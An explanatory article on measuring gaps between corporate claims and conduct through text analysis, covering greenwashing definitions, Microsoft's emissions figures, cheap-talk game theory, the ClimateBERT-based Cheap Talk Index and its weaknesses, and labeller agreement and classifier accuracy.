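# Measuring the Gap Between What Companies Say and What They Do with Text Analysis: From Climate Reports to AI Safety Claims

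## What these methods measure and the terms they use

Text analysis of corporate disclosure uses software to turn what companies publish about themselves into numbers, so that researchers can compare one firm or one year with another. The work is most advanced in climate reporting. Researchers score annual and sustainability reports for features such as how vague their commitments are, then compare the scores with emissions or another outcome to try to identify companies whose claims go beyond their actions. AI developers publish similar documents about the safety of their models, and making safety claims that go beyond their actions is called safety-washing. It is less clear whether the methods work for AI safety, because there is no agreed outcome to compare the scores with, as there is with emissions.

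In 2020 Microsoft pledged to become carbon negative by 2030, meaning that it would remove more carbon than it emits. Its *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026) still includes the pledge, two pages after reporting that emissions rose 25% in a single year. The companion *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026) lists emissions of 12.88 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in fiscal 2020, 16.2 million in 2024 and 20.29 million in 2025, about 58% above the company's own baseline. AFP's *AI Race Weakens Climate Pledges At Google, Amazon* (2026) reports that Google's emissions have risen 82% since 2019 against a promise to halve them by 2030, and Amazon's 58% against a promise of carbon neutrality by 2040. Barrett's *Meta rethinks its 2030 climate goal as AI emissions soar* (2026) reports that Meta is reconsidering its 2030 goal. Dropping the goal would narrow the gap between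 Meta's promise and its emissions without reducing those emissions.

A computer program could find the paragraphs about climate in Microsoft's report, pick out the commitments and separate precise statements from vague ones. The carbon pledge has a date, and the sentence on construction waste has a figure (90.5% kept out of landfills and incinerators). The claim that the company is approaching the moment "with clarity and conviction" is vague because nobody could check it. A program could also track how the wording changes from year to year. In its *2025 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2025), Microsoft called the road to carbon negative "a marathon, not a sprint" when its emissions were 23.4% above the baseline.

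The program could extract the 25%, which Microsoft states openly, but not the reasons for the rise. Part of it comes from new data centres, and part from a decision to stop buying unbundled renewable energy certificates, which are claims on the output of existing wind or solar plants, sold separately from the electricity. Critics have long called that practice greenwashing, as S&P Global (2026) notes. Certificates lower the "market-based" count of emissions from purchased energy, which follows a company's contracts, but don't affect the "location-based" count, which follows the average mix of the local grid. In Microsoft's figures, the market-based count rose tenfold in a year, from 0.26 to 2.71 million tonnes, while the location-based count rose 21%, from 9.96 to 12.03 million. The Next Web's *Microsoft promised to be carbon negative. Its emissions just jumped 25%* attributes part of the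 jump to honesty. A scoring method that treated a higher total as worse conduct would penalize Microsoft for ending a practice its critics objected to.

Precise sentences can be just as hard to judge. Microsoft writes that it matched 100% of its electricity with renewable energy, which most labellers would call specific. In the fact sheet, long-term contracts and on-site generation cover 34.5 of 37.0 million megawatt-hours, about 93%, and Microsoft reaches 100% by also counting the renewable part of the ordinary grid supply. Smith and Nakagawa (2026) explain this definition in a footnote to *Responsibly building the AI future*, the report's foreword. A program that labels one sentence at a time would miss both the footnote and the foreword's chart, which shows actual emissions of 20 million tonnes below a modelled line that rises to 34 million, Microsoft's estimate of its emissions without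 four of its own measures.

### Greenwashing and its neighbours

Greenwashing means giving a misleadingly good picture of one's environmental conduct. Authors differ on whether it must be deliberate. Calamai, Balalau and colleagues (*Detecting Greenwashing*, 2025) start from the Oxford English Dictionary, which defines the word as misleading the public by a false show of environmental responsibility. They take this to imply a deliberate act, but concede that many cases come from error or miscommunication by companies trying to follow the disclosure standards. Lublóy, Keresztúri and Berlinger (*Quantifying firm-level greenwashing*) use Merriam-Webster's definition, which requires only making a product or policy appear less damaging than it is. Other authors they cite emphasize selective disclosure, where a company publishes good news and withholds bad news.

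According to Calamai and colleagues' summary, Bernini and colleagues reviewed definitions of greenwashing and found agreement only that it involves a gap between what a company discloses and what it does. Researchers can estimate both sides of this gap without knowing anyone's state of mind. However, a company can have a gap without deceiving anyone. For example, Microsoft's emissions are moving away from its 2030 pledge, and the company told its readers so.

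Lying about data is different from greenwashing in the narrower sense of the term. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect an emissions test and alter the result. Calamai and colleagues set the case apart as outright manipulation, while Lublóy and colleagues list it among the infamous examples of greenwashing, since the company also promoted the cars as eco-friendly. The narrower usage is better for text analysis because false figures read exactly like true ones, and if a researcher also relies on them to measure performance, the fraud makes the gap look smaller.

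Honest mistakes can also make a company look better than it is. In its 2026 fact sheet, Microsoft recalculated its water figures for all earlier years, partly because better data capture had revealed volumes it hadn't reported. Smith School of Business' *The many shades of greenwashing* points out that clothing firms can greenwash without meaning to when they don't deal directly with the mills that weave their fabrics and so don't fully understand their supply chain.

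Greenhushing is when a company says little about its environmental record. Calamai and colleagues use the word for any deliberate silence about that record, which companies may choose as regulation tightens and accusations of greenwashing become more damaging. Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki (2026), in *Same Firms, Different Verdicts*, use it only for companies that perform well but under-communicate. These companies may think it wrong to profit from doing the right thing, or fear a backlash from investors who care mainly about returns.

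### Talk and performance

*The Drivers of Greenwashing* (Delmas and Burbano, 2011) classifies companies by both their environmental performance and how positively they communicate about it. Many later studies build on this scheme.

| | Low performance | High performance |
|---|---|---|
| **High talk** | Greenwashing firm | Vocal green firm |
| **Low talk** | Silent brown firm | Silent green firm |

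General Electric is their example of greenwashing by a whole firm, because its "Ecomagination" campaign advertised the company's environmental work while it lobbied against new clean-air requirements. Microsoft can serve as an example of a vocal green firm on water. In fiscal 2025 it replenished over 14 million cubic metres, more than the 13.3 million it withdrew, and announced the result as a milestone. Half the withdrawals came from areas under water stress, however, so a stricter judge might disagree with this classification. Some winemakers are silent green firms that pay for organic production and certification but prefer not to signal it. Silent brown firms are hard to name because they say nothing. A cement maker with high emissions that publishes nothing about the climate would be one, and a method that scores text would have no climate statements from it to analyse.

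Microsoft therefore looks like a vocal green firm on water and a greenwashing firm on carbon, so its category depends on which outcome the researcher chooses. The greenwashing category is also broader than Delmas and Burbano's description of greenwashing as misleading consumers. It requires only poor performance and positive communication, so it includes a heavy emitter that truthfully advertises a real improvement.

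The authors sorted firms into two levels of performance for simplicity, but say that performance is really a spectrum. Later researchers treat it as one by calculating a gap score, usually the difference between a standardised score for talk and one for performance.

### The materials

An annual report is a company's yearly account to its investors. Listed companies in the United States file theirs with the securities regulator on Form 10-K. A sustainability report covers environmental and social matters for a wider public. Companies long published sustainability reports voluntarily, and the Global Reporting Initiative issued its first guidelines in 2000. EU law now requires many companies to publish them. Researchers split these documents into sentences or paragraphs, and a program labels each one. The choice of document can affect the results. Microsoft puts its prose in a report and most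 of its numbers in a separate fact sheet, so the company may look vaguer to a researcher who downloads only the report. The contents may also be unchecked. Deloitte's review of the fact sheet covered specified figures for fiscal 2025 and gave no assurance on earlier years, goals or progress towards them.

The Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), which the Financial Stability Board and the G20 created in 2015, made 11 recommendations on what companies should disclose about climate. They fall under governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. One governance recommendation covers the board's oversight of climate matters. Switzerland has required TCFD disclosure from large public companies, banks and insurers since January 2024, and the newer standards of the International Sustainability Standards Board are incorporating the recommendations. Researchers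 use the recommendations as ready-made labels for text analysis. A program sorts passages by recommendation, and the researcher looks for topics that get little coverage, such as targets in a report that has many pages on strategy and almost nothing on targets.

Emission scopes divide a company's greenhouse gases by where they arise. Scope 1 covers its own operations, such as boilers and vehicles. Scope 2 covers the energy it buys, and Scope 3 covers the rest of the value chain, from suppliers' factories to customers' use of its products. A study that counted only Scopes 1 and 2 would report 2.9 million tonnes for Microsoft in 2025 instead of 20.3 million. Many researchers also divide emissions by revenue to compare large firms with small ones, which can make a company appear to improve even as its total emissions rise. Microsoft's total rose between 2020 and 2025, but its emissions per million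 dollars of revenue fell from 91.3 tonnes to 75.0. Amazon's emissions rose on both measures in its latest year. *Amazon's rising carbon footprint 'not a one-year story,' CSO says* (McDonnell, 2026) reports 113 grams per dollar, up from 109.

Agencies sell investors ESG ratings, which score a company's environmental, social and governance record. These agencies often disagree. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki cite correlations close to 0.99 between credit rating agencies, but frequently below 0.60 between ESG rating agencies. A study that uses one agency's ratings to measure performance might therefore get a different result with another's.

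### The tools

The simplest tool is a keyword count. The researcher draws up a list ("emissions", "net zero", "renewable") and counts how often the words occur, perhaps giving more weight to words that few documents contain. Anyone can check the result, but the count doesn't distinguish a company that has cut its emissions from one that hopes to. Word counts do surprisingly well at identifying the topic of a passage. Calamai and colleagues report one comparison, on sorting text by TCFD recommendation, in which weighted word frequencies scored 0.867 and a specialised language model scored 0.852, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

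A fine-tuned classifier starts as a language model that has learned general patterns of language from a large body of text. People label a set of paragraphs by hand, say as specific or non-specific, and further training adjusts the model until it reproduces their labels. ClimateBERT, a model built for this field, was also trained on climate news, research abstracts and company reports before it was fine-tuned on labeled paragraphs. The Cheap Talk Index is the share of a report's climate commitments that are classified as non-specific, calculated using classifiers of this kind.

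A prompted large language model doesn't need a labelled training set. The researcher writes an instruction that defines each label, adds the passage and asks which label applies. Changing a definition then takes a minute instead of a new round of labelling. But the answers can change with the wording of the instruction or a new version of the model, and the researcher still needs some hand-labelled passages to check their accuracy.

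That check usually ends in an F1 score. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 paragraphs are vague, and a program flags 120, of which 80 really are. Its precision is 80/120, or 0.67, and its recall is 80/100, or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.73

Accuracy would be misleading here because a program that never flagged a paragraph as vague would be right 90% of the time without finding any vague ones. In the studies that Calamai and colleagues collect, ClimateBERT reaches an F1 of 99.1 out of 100 at recognising paragraphs about climate and 77 at telling specific ones from vague ones. A much simpler model based on word counts gets 75 on the second task, so the language model improves the score very little.

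F1 treats the human labels as the truth, so it matters how much the labellers agree with each other, which is called inter-annotator agreement. If two people each call half of 100 paragraphs vague, they would give the same label to about 50 by chance. If they actually match on 80, they have covered 30 of the 50 points between chance and perfect agreement, which gives a score of about 0.6. Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement, uses the same logic and also handles more than two labellers and missing labels. Calamai and colleagues found low agreement in several tasks that require judgement, and they warn that this makes the models' reported performance less reliable.

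To relate talk to performance, researchers often use a panel regression with fixed effects. A panel follows the same companies over several years. If the question is whether vaguer reports go with higher emissions, comparing a steelmaker with a bank tells us little, because the steelmaker emits more whatever either of them writes. The regression deals with this by giving each company and each year a term of its own:

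emissions (firm, year) = β × vagueness (firm, year) + firm term + year term + error

The firm term controls for everything about a company that stays constant, and the year term for everything that affects all companies alike in a given year, such as an energy crisis. β then measures whether a company emits more than usual, for itself and for that year, when it writes more vaguely than usual. A merger could still change both the wording and the emissions, and β doesn't show whether the wording affects the emissions or the reverse. Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki had data on 200 large European firms for a single year, 2023. They compared each firm's score from CDP, which grades companies on a climate questionnaire, with the intensity of its Scope 1 and 2 emissions. With one observation per firm, they couldn't include firm terms, so lasting differences between companies that their other variables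 don't capture may still affect the results.

### The size of the field

Calamai and colleagues reviewed 61 works on language processing, many of which cover only one step, such as finding the passages about climate. Lublóy and colleagues looked for quantitative, firm-level measures of greenwashing, whether or not they involve text. Their search of Google Scholar in January and February 2024 returned 854 studies. They removed 245 duplicates and 507 that failed their criteria, then added nine from bibliographies and citations. This left 111 studies, 85 of them published in academic journals. An earlier, narrower search by Bernini and colleagues found 14.

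Of the 111 studies, 52 concern Chinese firms and 20 American ones, so much of what researchers know about greenwashing scores comes from China. Only nine studies use actual incidents of greenwashing. The others calculate a number that suggests where greenwashing may be happening. Calamai and colleagues met the same problem when they reviewed programs that analyze language. They found no dataset of verified cases, so most of the programs have been tested on substitutes such as vagueness or tone.

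## Cheap talk and the share of vague commitments

*How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions* (Bingler, Kraus and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Cheap Talk Index (CTI) to measure how vague companies' climate commitments are. The name comes from game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. There, cheap talk is a message the sender loses nothing by sending, and it can be precise or vague.

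### Cheap talk in game theory

Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that a message shouldn't be ignored just because it is cheap, meaning that it doesn't directly affect anyone's payoff. People act on what they hear, and their actions do affect payoffs. If a false message would lead the listener to do something that is also bad for the speaker, the speaker has no reason to lie.

Their example is a job applicant, Sally, and an employer, Rayco, which has a demanding job and an undemanding one. Rayco can't tell whether Sally's ability is high or low and thinks both equally likely. If her ability is high, the demanding job is worth 2 to her and the undemanding one 0. If her ability is low, the demanding job is worth 0 and the undemanding one 1. Rayco also does better when the job fits her ability. Sally therefore tells Rayco her ability, and Rayco can believe her.

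Now suppose the demanding job pays so well that it is worth 2 to Sally even if her ability is low. She would claim high ability in either case, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim. It falls back on its original guess and gives her the undemanding job, which is safer for it. Game theorists call messages that are unrelated to the truth "babbling". A babbling outcome is always possible, even when interests match, because a speaker has no reason to be careful when the listener ignores them. Farrell and Rabin call that outcome absurd in the first version of the example, where Sally and Rayco share a language and want the same thing.

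Most real cases fall between these two. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows some quantity and a receiver who acts on the sender's report. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the quantity lies in. Under further assumptions, the messages carry more information when the two sides' preferences are more alike. A corrigendum (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrected errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem still holds.

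In an invented climate example, a company knows how far it will cut its emissions by 2035, while investors think every figure from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Investors want to guess the true figure, but the company wants their guess to be 10 percentage points too high. Each side's loss grows with the square of the difference between the investors' guess and the guess that side wants. If investors took exact figures at face value, a company planning a 25% cut would announce 35%. Investors would learn to subtract 10 points, companies would respond by adding 20, and exact figures would soon become uninformative.

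Two vague messages work better. Companies planning to cut less than 30% call their plans "modest", and the rest call theirs "ambitious". Investors guess the middle of each range, which is 15% for "modest" and 65% for "ambitious". The company planning a 25% cut would like them to guess 35%. A guess of 15% is 20 points away from that and a guess of 65% is 30 points away, so the company does best by telling the truth. The boundary between the ranges has to be the point where a company is indifferent between the two messages. If *b* is the exaggeration that the company wants and *a* is the boundary, both as fractions of 1, then

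a + b = ½ × [a/2 + (1 + a)/2], which gives a = ½ − 2b

With b = 0.1, the boundary is 0.3 and at most two messages are possible. If the company wanted to exaggerate by only 5 points, three messages would be possible. At 25 points or more, only babbling is left.

In this model, only the vague messages are credible, so a researcher who assumed that vague statements carry no information would draw the wrong conclusions about this company.

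Companies that care only about their share price are more like Sally in the second version of the example, since all of them want investors to think they are sustainable. *Demystifying Cheap Sustainability Talks* (2025) shows that their claims can still be partly credible if investors are also unsure about future profits. If companies with weaker prospects make green claims more readily, investors treat a claim as good news about sustainability but bad news about cash flow. In equilibrium, the premium that green investors pay exactly offsets the discount for weaker cash flow, so a company gains nothing by making a false claim.

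The paper tests this by counting words in what managers of US public companies say on earnings calls. An increase of one standard deviation in sustainability talk goes with about 10% lower earnings growth and 1.5% lower sales growth over two years. This fits the model, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that managers bring up sustainability when they have little good to say about profits. The paper measures how sustainable the companies were only indirectly, through changes in the holdings of institutional investors from countries with strong environmental norms. These changes show at best that those investors found the claims credible.

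### Cheap talk in climate research

Bingler and colleagues call a commitment "cheap talk" based on its content, regardless of what it costs the company to make. Under their rule, quoted by IPE, a news outlet for pension investors, a paragraph is specific if it contains "detailed performance information, details of actions, or tangible and verifiable targets", and non-specific otherwise.

A specific pledge can still be cheap talk. Suppose a cement company promises to cut its Scope 1 emissions by 42% between 2020 and 2045. The promise is specific because it has a figure, a baseline and a date. But everyone who signed it will have retired by 2045, and the company may face no legal or contractual penalty for missing the target. Investors may not punish failure either. *Demystifying Cheap Sustainability Talks* cites work by Jiang and colleagues, who found that a substantial share of firms miss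 their climate targets or quietly abandon them, with little response from markets or the media.

A vague statement can also harm the company that makes it. Suppose the chair of an oil company writes in the annual report that the company no longer sees its future in oil. The statement is probably non-specific by the rule above because it has no date, figure or plan. But banks might charge the company more for long-term loans, and its best geologists might look for other jobs. Investors could learn a lot from the statement because a company that meant to go on drilling would be unlikely to make it.

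Specific statements also differ in how easily a company could lie in them. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of the theory into two kinds of model. In models of verifiable disclosure, the sender can withhold information but can't lie, while in the models that follow Crawford and Sobel, the sender can say anything. An audited figure for last year's emissions is close to verifiable disclosure. A target for 2045 is closer to cheap talk, because nobody can check yet whether the company will meet it. Both count as specific under the rule, so both lower a company's CTI.

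The index therefore measures how a company words its commitments and leaves out what the company would lose by breaking them, which matters more in game theory. But wording is much easier to observe, and vagueness is a problem in itself because nobody can later show that the company broke a vague promise.

### How ClimateBERT learned climate language

To score thousands of reports, the researchers needed a program that could recognise commitments in many different wordings, so they used ClimateBERT. Webersinke, Kraus and colleagues (*ClimateBert*, 2021) built it from DistilRoBERTa, a smaller version of the language model RoBERTa. RoBERTa had learned general English from 160 gigabytes of text, including books, Wikipedia, news and web pages. The ClimateBERT team found an overlap of only 57% between the vocabulary of that text and the vocabulary of climate writing.

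They collected 2,046,523 climate-related paragraphs to fill the gap. About 1.03 million came from news articles, 531,000 from research abstracts, and 490,000 from the climate and sustainability reports of more than 600 companies. They left out full research articles as too specialised and Twitter posts as too noisy. They also added 235 common climate terms and word pieces to the model's vocabulary.

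The further training was a fill-in-the-blank exercise. The program hid random words in a paragraph, and the model gave a probability to every word that might fill each gap. Training then adjusted the model to give the hidden word a higher probability. Nobody had to label the paragraphs, because the hidden words were the answers.

The team tested the model on paragraphs they had held back. Its loss, the average of −log(probability given to the hidden word), fell from 2.238 to 1.157, so the typical probability it gave to the right word rose from about 11% to about 31%. The model improved much less at recognising climate-related paragraphs, where its F1 score rose only from 0.986 to 0.989 because the general model was already nearly perfect.

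### Three classifiers and a ratio

At this stage ClimateBERT could predict words but couldn't label commitments. Before fine-tuning it, researchers add a small layer that converts the model's representation of a paragraph into a probability for each label. The CTI needs three classifiers made this way.

The first classifier finds paragraphs about climate. ClimateBERT's *Dataset Card for climate_detection* lists 1,300 labelled paragraphs for training, a small number by the standards of language models, and 400 for testing. A second classifier picks out commitments, and a third labels paragraphs as specific or not. How far people agree on which paragraphs are specific limits how accurate the index can be.

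The table shows how the scheme would treat five invented paragraphs. The labels follow from the definitions and don't come from running the program.

| Paragraph | About climate? | Commitment or action? | Specific? | Effect on the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The board met eleven times this year." | No | – | – | None |
| "Floods could interrupt production at our coastal plants." | Yes | No | – | None |
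| "We are determined to play our part in the transition to net zero." | Yes | Yes | No | Raises it |
| "We will cut Scope 1 emissions by 40% between 2019 and 2030." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lowers it |
| "In 2019 we installed heat pumps at three plants, saving 900 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Lowers it |

The last paragraph describes something the company has already done, which isn't a commitment in the ordinary sense. It still counts because the classifier, according to ClimateBERT's *Model Card for distilroberta-base-climate-commitment*, separates paragraphs about "climate commitments and actions" from the rest. The index therefore mixes promises with reports of past work, so a company can lower its score by describing old projects in detail, even if its promises stay just as vague.

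In slides on the study, Bingler and colleagues give the formula for company *i* in year *t*:

CTI(i, t) = non-specific commitment paragraphs(i, t) / all commitment paragraphs(i, t)

A score of 0 means that every commitment is specific, and 1 means that every commitment is vague. An abstract for an earlier version of the study, *Cheap Talk in Corporate Climate Commitments*, describes cheap talk as the share of "precise versus imprecise" commitments. Read literally, that would reverse the scale, but the formula shows that a higher score means a larger share of vague commitments.

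A report with no commitment paragraphs has no score, because the formula would divide zero by zero. High-emitting companies that make no commitments therefore can't score badly. Scores are also unstable for companies that make few commitments. If a report has only two commitment paragraphs, changing the label on one moves the index by 0.5, compared with 0.05 in a report with 20.

The score also depends on whether the program labels paragraphs or sentences. Suppose a paragraph has two sentences, "We take our responsibility to the climate seriously" and one that gives a dated target. The paragraph as a whole is specific, so the score is 0. If the program labels each sentence separately, the first is vague and the score is 0.5. According to the model card, the commitment classifier may perform poorly on single sentences because it was trained on paragraphs.

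*Corporate sustainability reporting directive impact on risk framing and commitment specificity* (Bax, Paterlini and Valentini, 2026) nevertheless applied the method to sentences. It scored the sustainability reports of the companies in the EURO STOXX 50, an index of 50 large eurozone firms. The median CTI was 0.550 in 2020 to 2023 and 0.592 in 2024, the first year covered by a new EU directive on sustainability reporting. The study had only one year of data under the directive and no comparison group, so the rise may have other causes. The medians give a rough idea of what scores look like in practice, but they are not comparable with scores for whole paragraphs.

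### How a company can lower its score without changing its conduct

Suppose a company's annual report contains 20 commitment paragraphs, of which 8 are vague:

CTI = 8 / 20 = 0.40

The next year the company repeats all 20 and adds 10 new ones. They describe small things in exact detail, such as the 412 low-energy bulbs in its Leeds office, or the 14 flights that one department replaced with video calls. All ten count as specific:

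CTI = 8 / 30 = 0.27

The score has fallen by a third, although the company's plans haven't changed, its emissions have barely changed, and the 8 vague paragraphs are still in the report. If the company added 60 specific paragraphs instead of 10, the score would fall to 0.10.

The first-year score of 0.40 could itself understate how vague the company's promises are. Suppose that 10 of the original 20 paragraphs describe finished projects in detail and the other 10 are promises. If all 8 vague paragraphs are among the promises, then 80% of the promises are vague. An investor who cares about the future would want that figure, but the index doesn't report it separately.

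The numbers of vague and specific paragraphs would be more informative than the ratio alone. In the dilution example, the vague paragraphs stay at 8 while the specific ones rise from 12 to 22, so a reader could see that the company had added specific paragraphs without reducing the number of vague ones. The reader still couldn't tell from the counts that the additions were trivial.

Trivial commitments are a problem for the index because a specific plan to change light bulbs lowers the score as much as a specific plan to close a coal-fired power station. A bank that wrote ten specific paragraphs about the electricity used in its branches and one vague paragraph about its loans to oil producers would score 1/11, or 0.09, even though the loans matter far more for the climate.

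Ambition also makes no difference to the score. A promise to cut emissions by 2% by 2040 is as specific as a promise to halve them by 2030. *Discourse vs emissions* (2025) scores the ambition of targets separately from commitment and specificity in the reports of 828 US-listed companies. Larger companies and heavier emitters disclosed more commitments and actions than their peers, but these disclosures didn't consistently come with quantitative targets such as net-zero pledges. Researchers could therefore reach different conclusions about these companies depending on whether they looked only at commitments or at targets.

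Repetition can raise or lower the index. If the company with 20 commitment paragraphs repeats one precise target in five more places, its index falls from 0.40 to 0.32 (8/25). If it repeats a vague slogan five times instead, the index rises to 0.52 (13/25). Readers learn nothing new in either case. Long reports repeat their main messages in the chair's letter, the strategy chapter and the summary, so some of the difference between companies' indexes may come from how they lay out their reports.

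Finally, the classifiers cannot check whether a statement is true. *Demystifying Cheap Sustainability Talks* cites work by Cohen and colleagues showing that misstated carbon emissions are widespread among US public companies. A paragraph about a cut in emissions would count as specific even if the figure in it were wrong. The same goes for promises that a company is failing to keep. Microsoft's 2030 pledge would lower its cheap talk score even though its emissions have risen since it made the pledge.

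This matters because companies adjust their wording to suit the algorithms that read their reports, as Cao and colleagues found. Bingler and colleagues cite that finding as one reason for choosing a language model over keywords. A language model is harder to fool than a keyword count, but dilution doesn't require fooling the model, because every label in the example above is correct.

### Commitments and vagueness from 2010 to 2020

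Bingler and colleagues applied the method to 14,584 annual reports for fiscal years 2010 to 2020 from companies in the MSCI World index, which covers large and medium-sized listed companies in developed countries. In a blog post for the Principles for Responsible Investment, an investor network, they say the sample includes 1,543 companies, based on the index's membership in January 2021. It therefore leaves out companies that had failed or left the index before then, so the trends may differ from those among large companies in general.

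Commitments rose by nearly 20% between 2010 and 2020, and cheap talk rose by almost 80%. Among financial companies, commitments rose by more than 150% and cheap talk by more than 60%. These figures are changes relative to 2010, not percentage points. If the share of commitments that are vague rose by 80%, it was at most 0.56 in 2010, because it can't exceed 1.

The 80% figure may not refer to the index. The blog post describes it as the increase in non-specific commitments compared with specific ones, which could mean the ratio of vague to specific commitments. Vagueness increases on either reading, but by very different amounts. If a company goes from 10 vague and 10 specific commitments to 18 vague and 10 specific, the ratio rises by 80%, from 1.0 to 1.8, while the index rises by only 29%, from 0.50 to 0.64.

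The index can also rise while investors get more information. Suppose a bank had 10 commitment paragraphs in 2010, 3 of them vague, and 25 in 2020, 12 of them vague. Its commitments grew by 150% and its index rose by 60%, from 0.30 to 0.48, much like the figures for the financial sector. The number of specific paragraphs, which investors can check, nearly doubled from 7 to 13, while the number of vague ones quadrupled.

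Bingler and colleagues analyzed annual reports rather than sustainability reports or earnings calls, which affects how to read the trend. They chose annual reports partly because initiatives such as the TCFD encourage companies to publish climate information there, and because investors expect to find financially relevant information there. They also expected the law to require climate information in annual reports before long, and they cite evidence that what companies disclose there is informative. They add that annual reports are legally binding, which gives companies more reason to be accurate.

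That legal force makes the statements less like cheap talk in the game-theoretic sense, since a false one can bring a lawsuit. It also gives a careful lawyer a reason to remove dates and figures, which raises the CTI. Bax and colleagues accept that high scores may come from legal caution, standardisation or templates rather than an intention to mislead. If companies came to see climate promises as a growing legal risk during the decade, some of the rise in vagueness could be due to caution.

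Some of the rise in the index could also come from where companies publish specific information. Over time, more of them published separate sustainability reports, and a company that moved its targets and figures into one would leave the general statements behind in the annual report. Its score would then rise even if it had published more specific information overall. Researchers could test this by scoring both documents together for each company and year and checking whether the index still rises.

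## Whether readers and models agree on what is specific

The Cheap Talk Index depends on judging whether each paragraph that makes a commitment is specific. In their survey, Calamai and colleagues give the definition behind the labels. A paragraph is specific if it gives "clear, tangible, and firm-specific details" about events, goals, actions or explanations that directly bear on how the company operates, what it plans or what it wants to achieve. Any other paragraph is non-specific. This definition is broader than the one IPE quoted because explanations can count as well as targets and results.

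Here are four invented paragraphs, each one sentence long:

- "Our pipeline division will halve its methane leaks between 2023 and 2028."
- "Sustainability is at the heart of everything we do."
- "Our credit committee considers climate risk before it approves a large loan."
- "We intend to lead our industry in low-carbon cement by 2030."

Most readers would call the methane pledge specific and the sentence about sustainability non-specific. They would probably disagree about the credit committee. Some would call that sentence specific because it names a body, an action and the occasion for it, which fits "firm-specific" in the definition. Others would point to "clear" in the same definition, because the sentence leaves out how large a large loan is and whether the committee has ever turned one down. The cement sentence has a product and a date, but "lead" could refer to sales, emissions per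 tonne or publicity, so nobody could say in 2030 whether the company had done it.

The same difficulty arises in real reports. Calamai, Balalau and Suchanek (2025), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, quote an investment firm that uses its own "red lines" to exclude the worst environmental, social and governance performers from a range of funds. The firm describes the rule and its purpose but not where the lines are. The labelling guidelines don't settle whether this counts as specific, because they don't cover how much detail is enough.

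### How far readers agree

The people who labelled paragraphs for Bingler and colleagues often disagreed about which ones were specific, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.17 according to Calamai and colleagues' survey. The survey also gives alphas from two other studies, 0.47 for environmental claims in company reports and 0.82 for green claims in marketing tweets. If half the paragraphs are specific, an alpha of 0.17 means that two readers agree on about 59% of them, compared with 50% by chance. On the same assumption, readers would agree on about 74% of the report claims and 91% of the tweets. The survey suggests that tweets are easier to label because they make sense on their own, while a paragraph from a report may depend on the pages around it. It is also simpler to decide whether a tweet makes a green claim than whether a paragraph has enough detail.

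An alpha this low means that many of the training labels may be wrong. Suppose that every paragraph has a right answer and that each reader finds it with probability *p*, independently of the others. If the two labels are equally common, alpha equals (2p − 1)², so an alpha of 0.17 implies that each reader is right about 71% of the time. The majority of three such readers would be right 79% of the time, so a model trained on their votes would still get the wrong label for about one paragraph in five. The majority of five would be right 84% of the time.

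Voting helps only if readers make mistakes independently. If two of the three think that naming a committee is enough detail, their view becomes the label, and three other readers might produce the opposite one. Researchers can instead ask readers to discuss each dispute until they agree. This makes the labels more consistent, but the rule they settle on may never get into the written definition. Leaving out the disputed paragraphs gives the cleanest labels, but it also inflates test results the most, because the data then excludes hard cases that are common in real reports. The published dataset has one label per paragraph, so researchers who reuse it can't see which labels were disputed.

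### How well models reproduce the labels

ClimateBERT's F1 of 77 on specificity is only slightly higher than the 75 of the model based on word counts and the 76 that the survey lists for another older program. Calamai, Balalau and Suchanek ran a wider comparison using macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the two labels, and estimated how much each result might vary with a different sample of test paragraphs.

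| Method | Macro F1 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 48.9 | 43.6–54.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction only | 68.0 | 62.8–73.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, instruction only | 71.6 | 66.7–76.5 |
| Weighted word counts | 72.4 | 67.4–77.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction only | 76.5 | 71.9–81.1 |
| Longformer, fine-tuned | 77.3 | 72.5–82.1 |
| DistilRoBERTa, fine-tuned | 77.5 | 72.4–82.6 |

The intervals for all methods except random guessing overlap one another, so the test barely separates a word count from a language model. The larger Llama model even did worse than the smaller one.

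The best models match the final labels on roughly three paragraphs in four, while two human readers match each other on about 59%. This doesn't necessarily mean the models have better judgement, because labels that come from a vote or a discussion are more consistent than one reader's and therefore easier to predict. A fine-tuned model may also learn the habits of a particular group of labellers. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* warns that models can learn conventions that labellers discussed informally and never wrote down. Such a model would do well on the test but might disagree with a new group of readers.

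The same study examined 503 errors that GPT-4o-mini made across its collection of climate datasets. The researchers blamed the model for 44.6% of them, found a clear labelling mistake in 16.6%, and considered the remaining 38.8% debatable. When two people sorted a subset of the errors into these three groups, their Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was only 0.395. The researchers traced four of the 20 specificity errors they sampled to unclear guidelines.

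### From wrong labels to wrong company scores

If the two labels are equally common and the model errs equally often in both directions, an F1 of 77 means that it gets 23% of paragraphs wrong. The share of vague commitments that it measures is then

measured share = 0.77 × true share + 0.23 × (1 − true share)

Suppose a company has 100 commitment paragraphs, 30 of them vague. The model correctly labels about 23 of these as vague but also mislabels about 16 of the other 70, so the company's score is 0.39 instead of 0.30. A second company has 50 vague paragraphs, also out of 100. Its score is correct at 0.50 because the two kinds of error cancel out. The real difference between the companies is 0.20, but the measured difference is 0.11. A company with no vague commitments would score 0.23, and one with only vague commitments would score 0.77.

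This compression doesn't change the order of the companies, and a researcher who knew the error rate could correct for it, since (0.39 − 0.23) / 0.54 = 0.30. But these are average results, and errors on individual paragraphs scatter the scores around them. Averaging over many paragraphs removes most of this scatter, as long as the errors are independent. With the same true shares, the model would tie the two companies or put them in the wrong order about a quarter of the time if each had only 20 commitment paragraphs, and about 4% of the time if each had 100.

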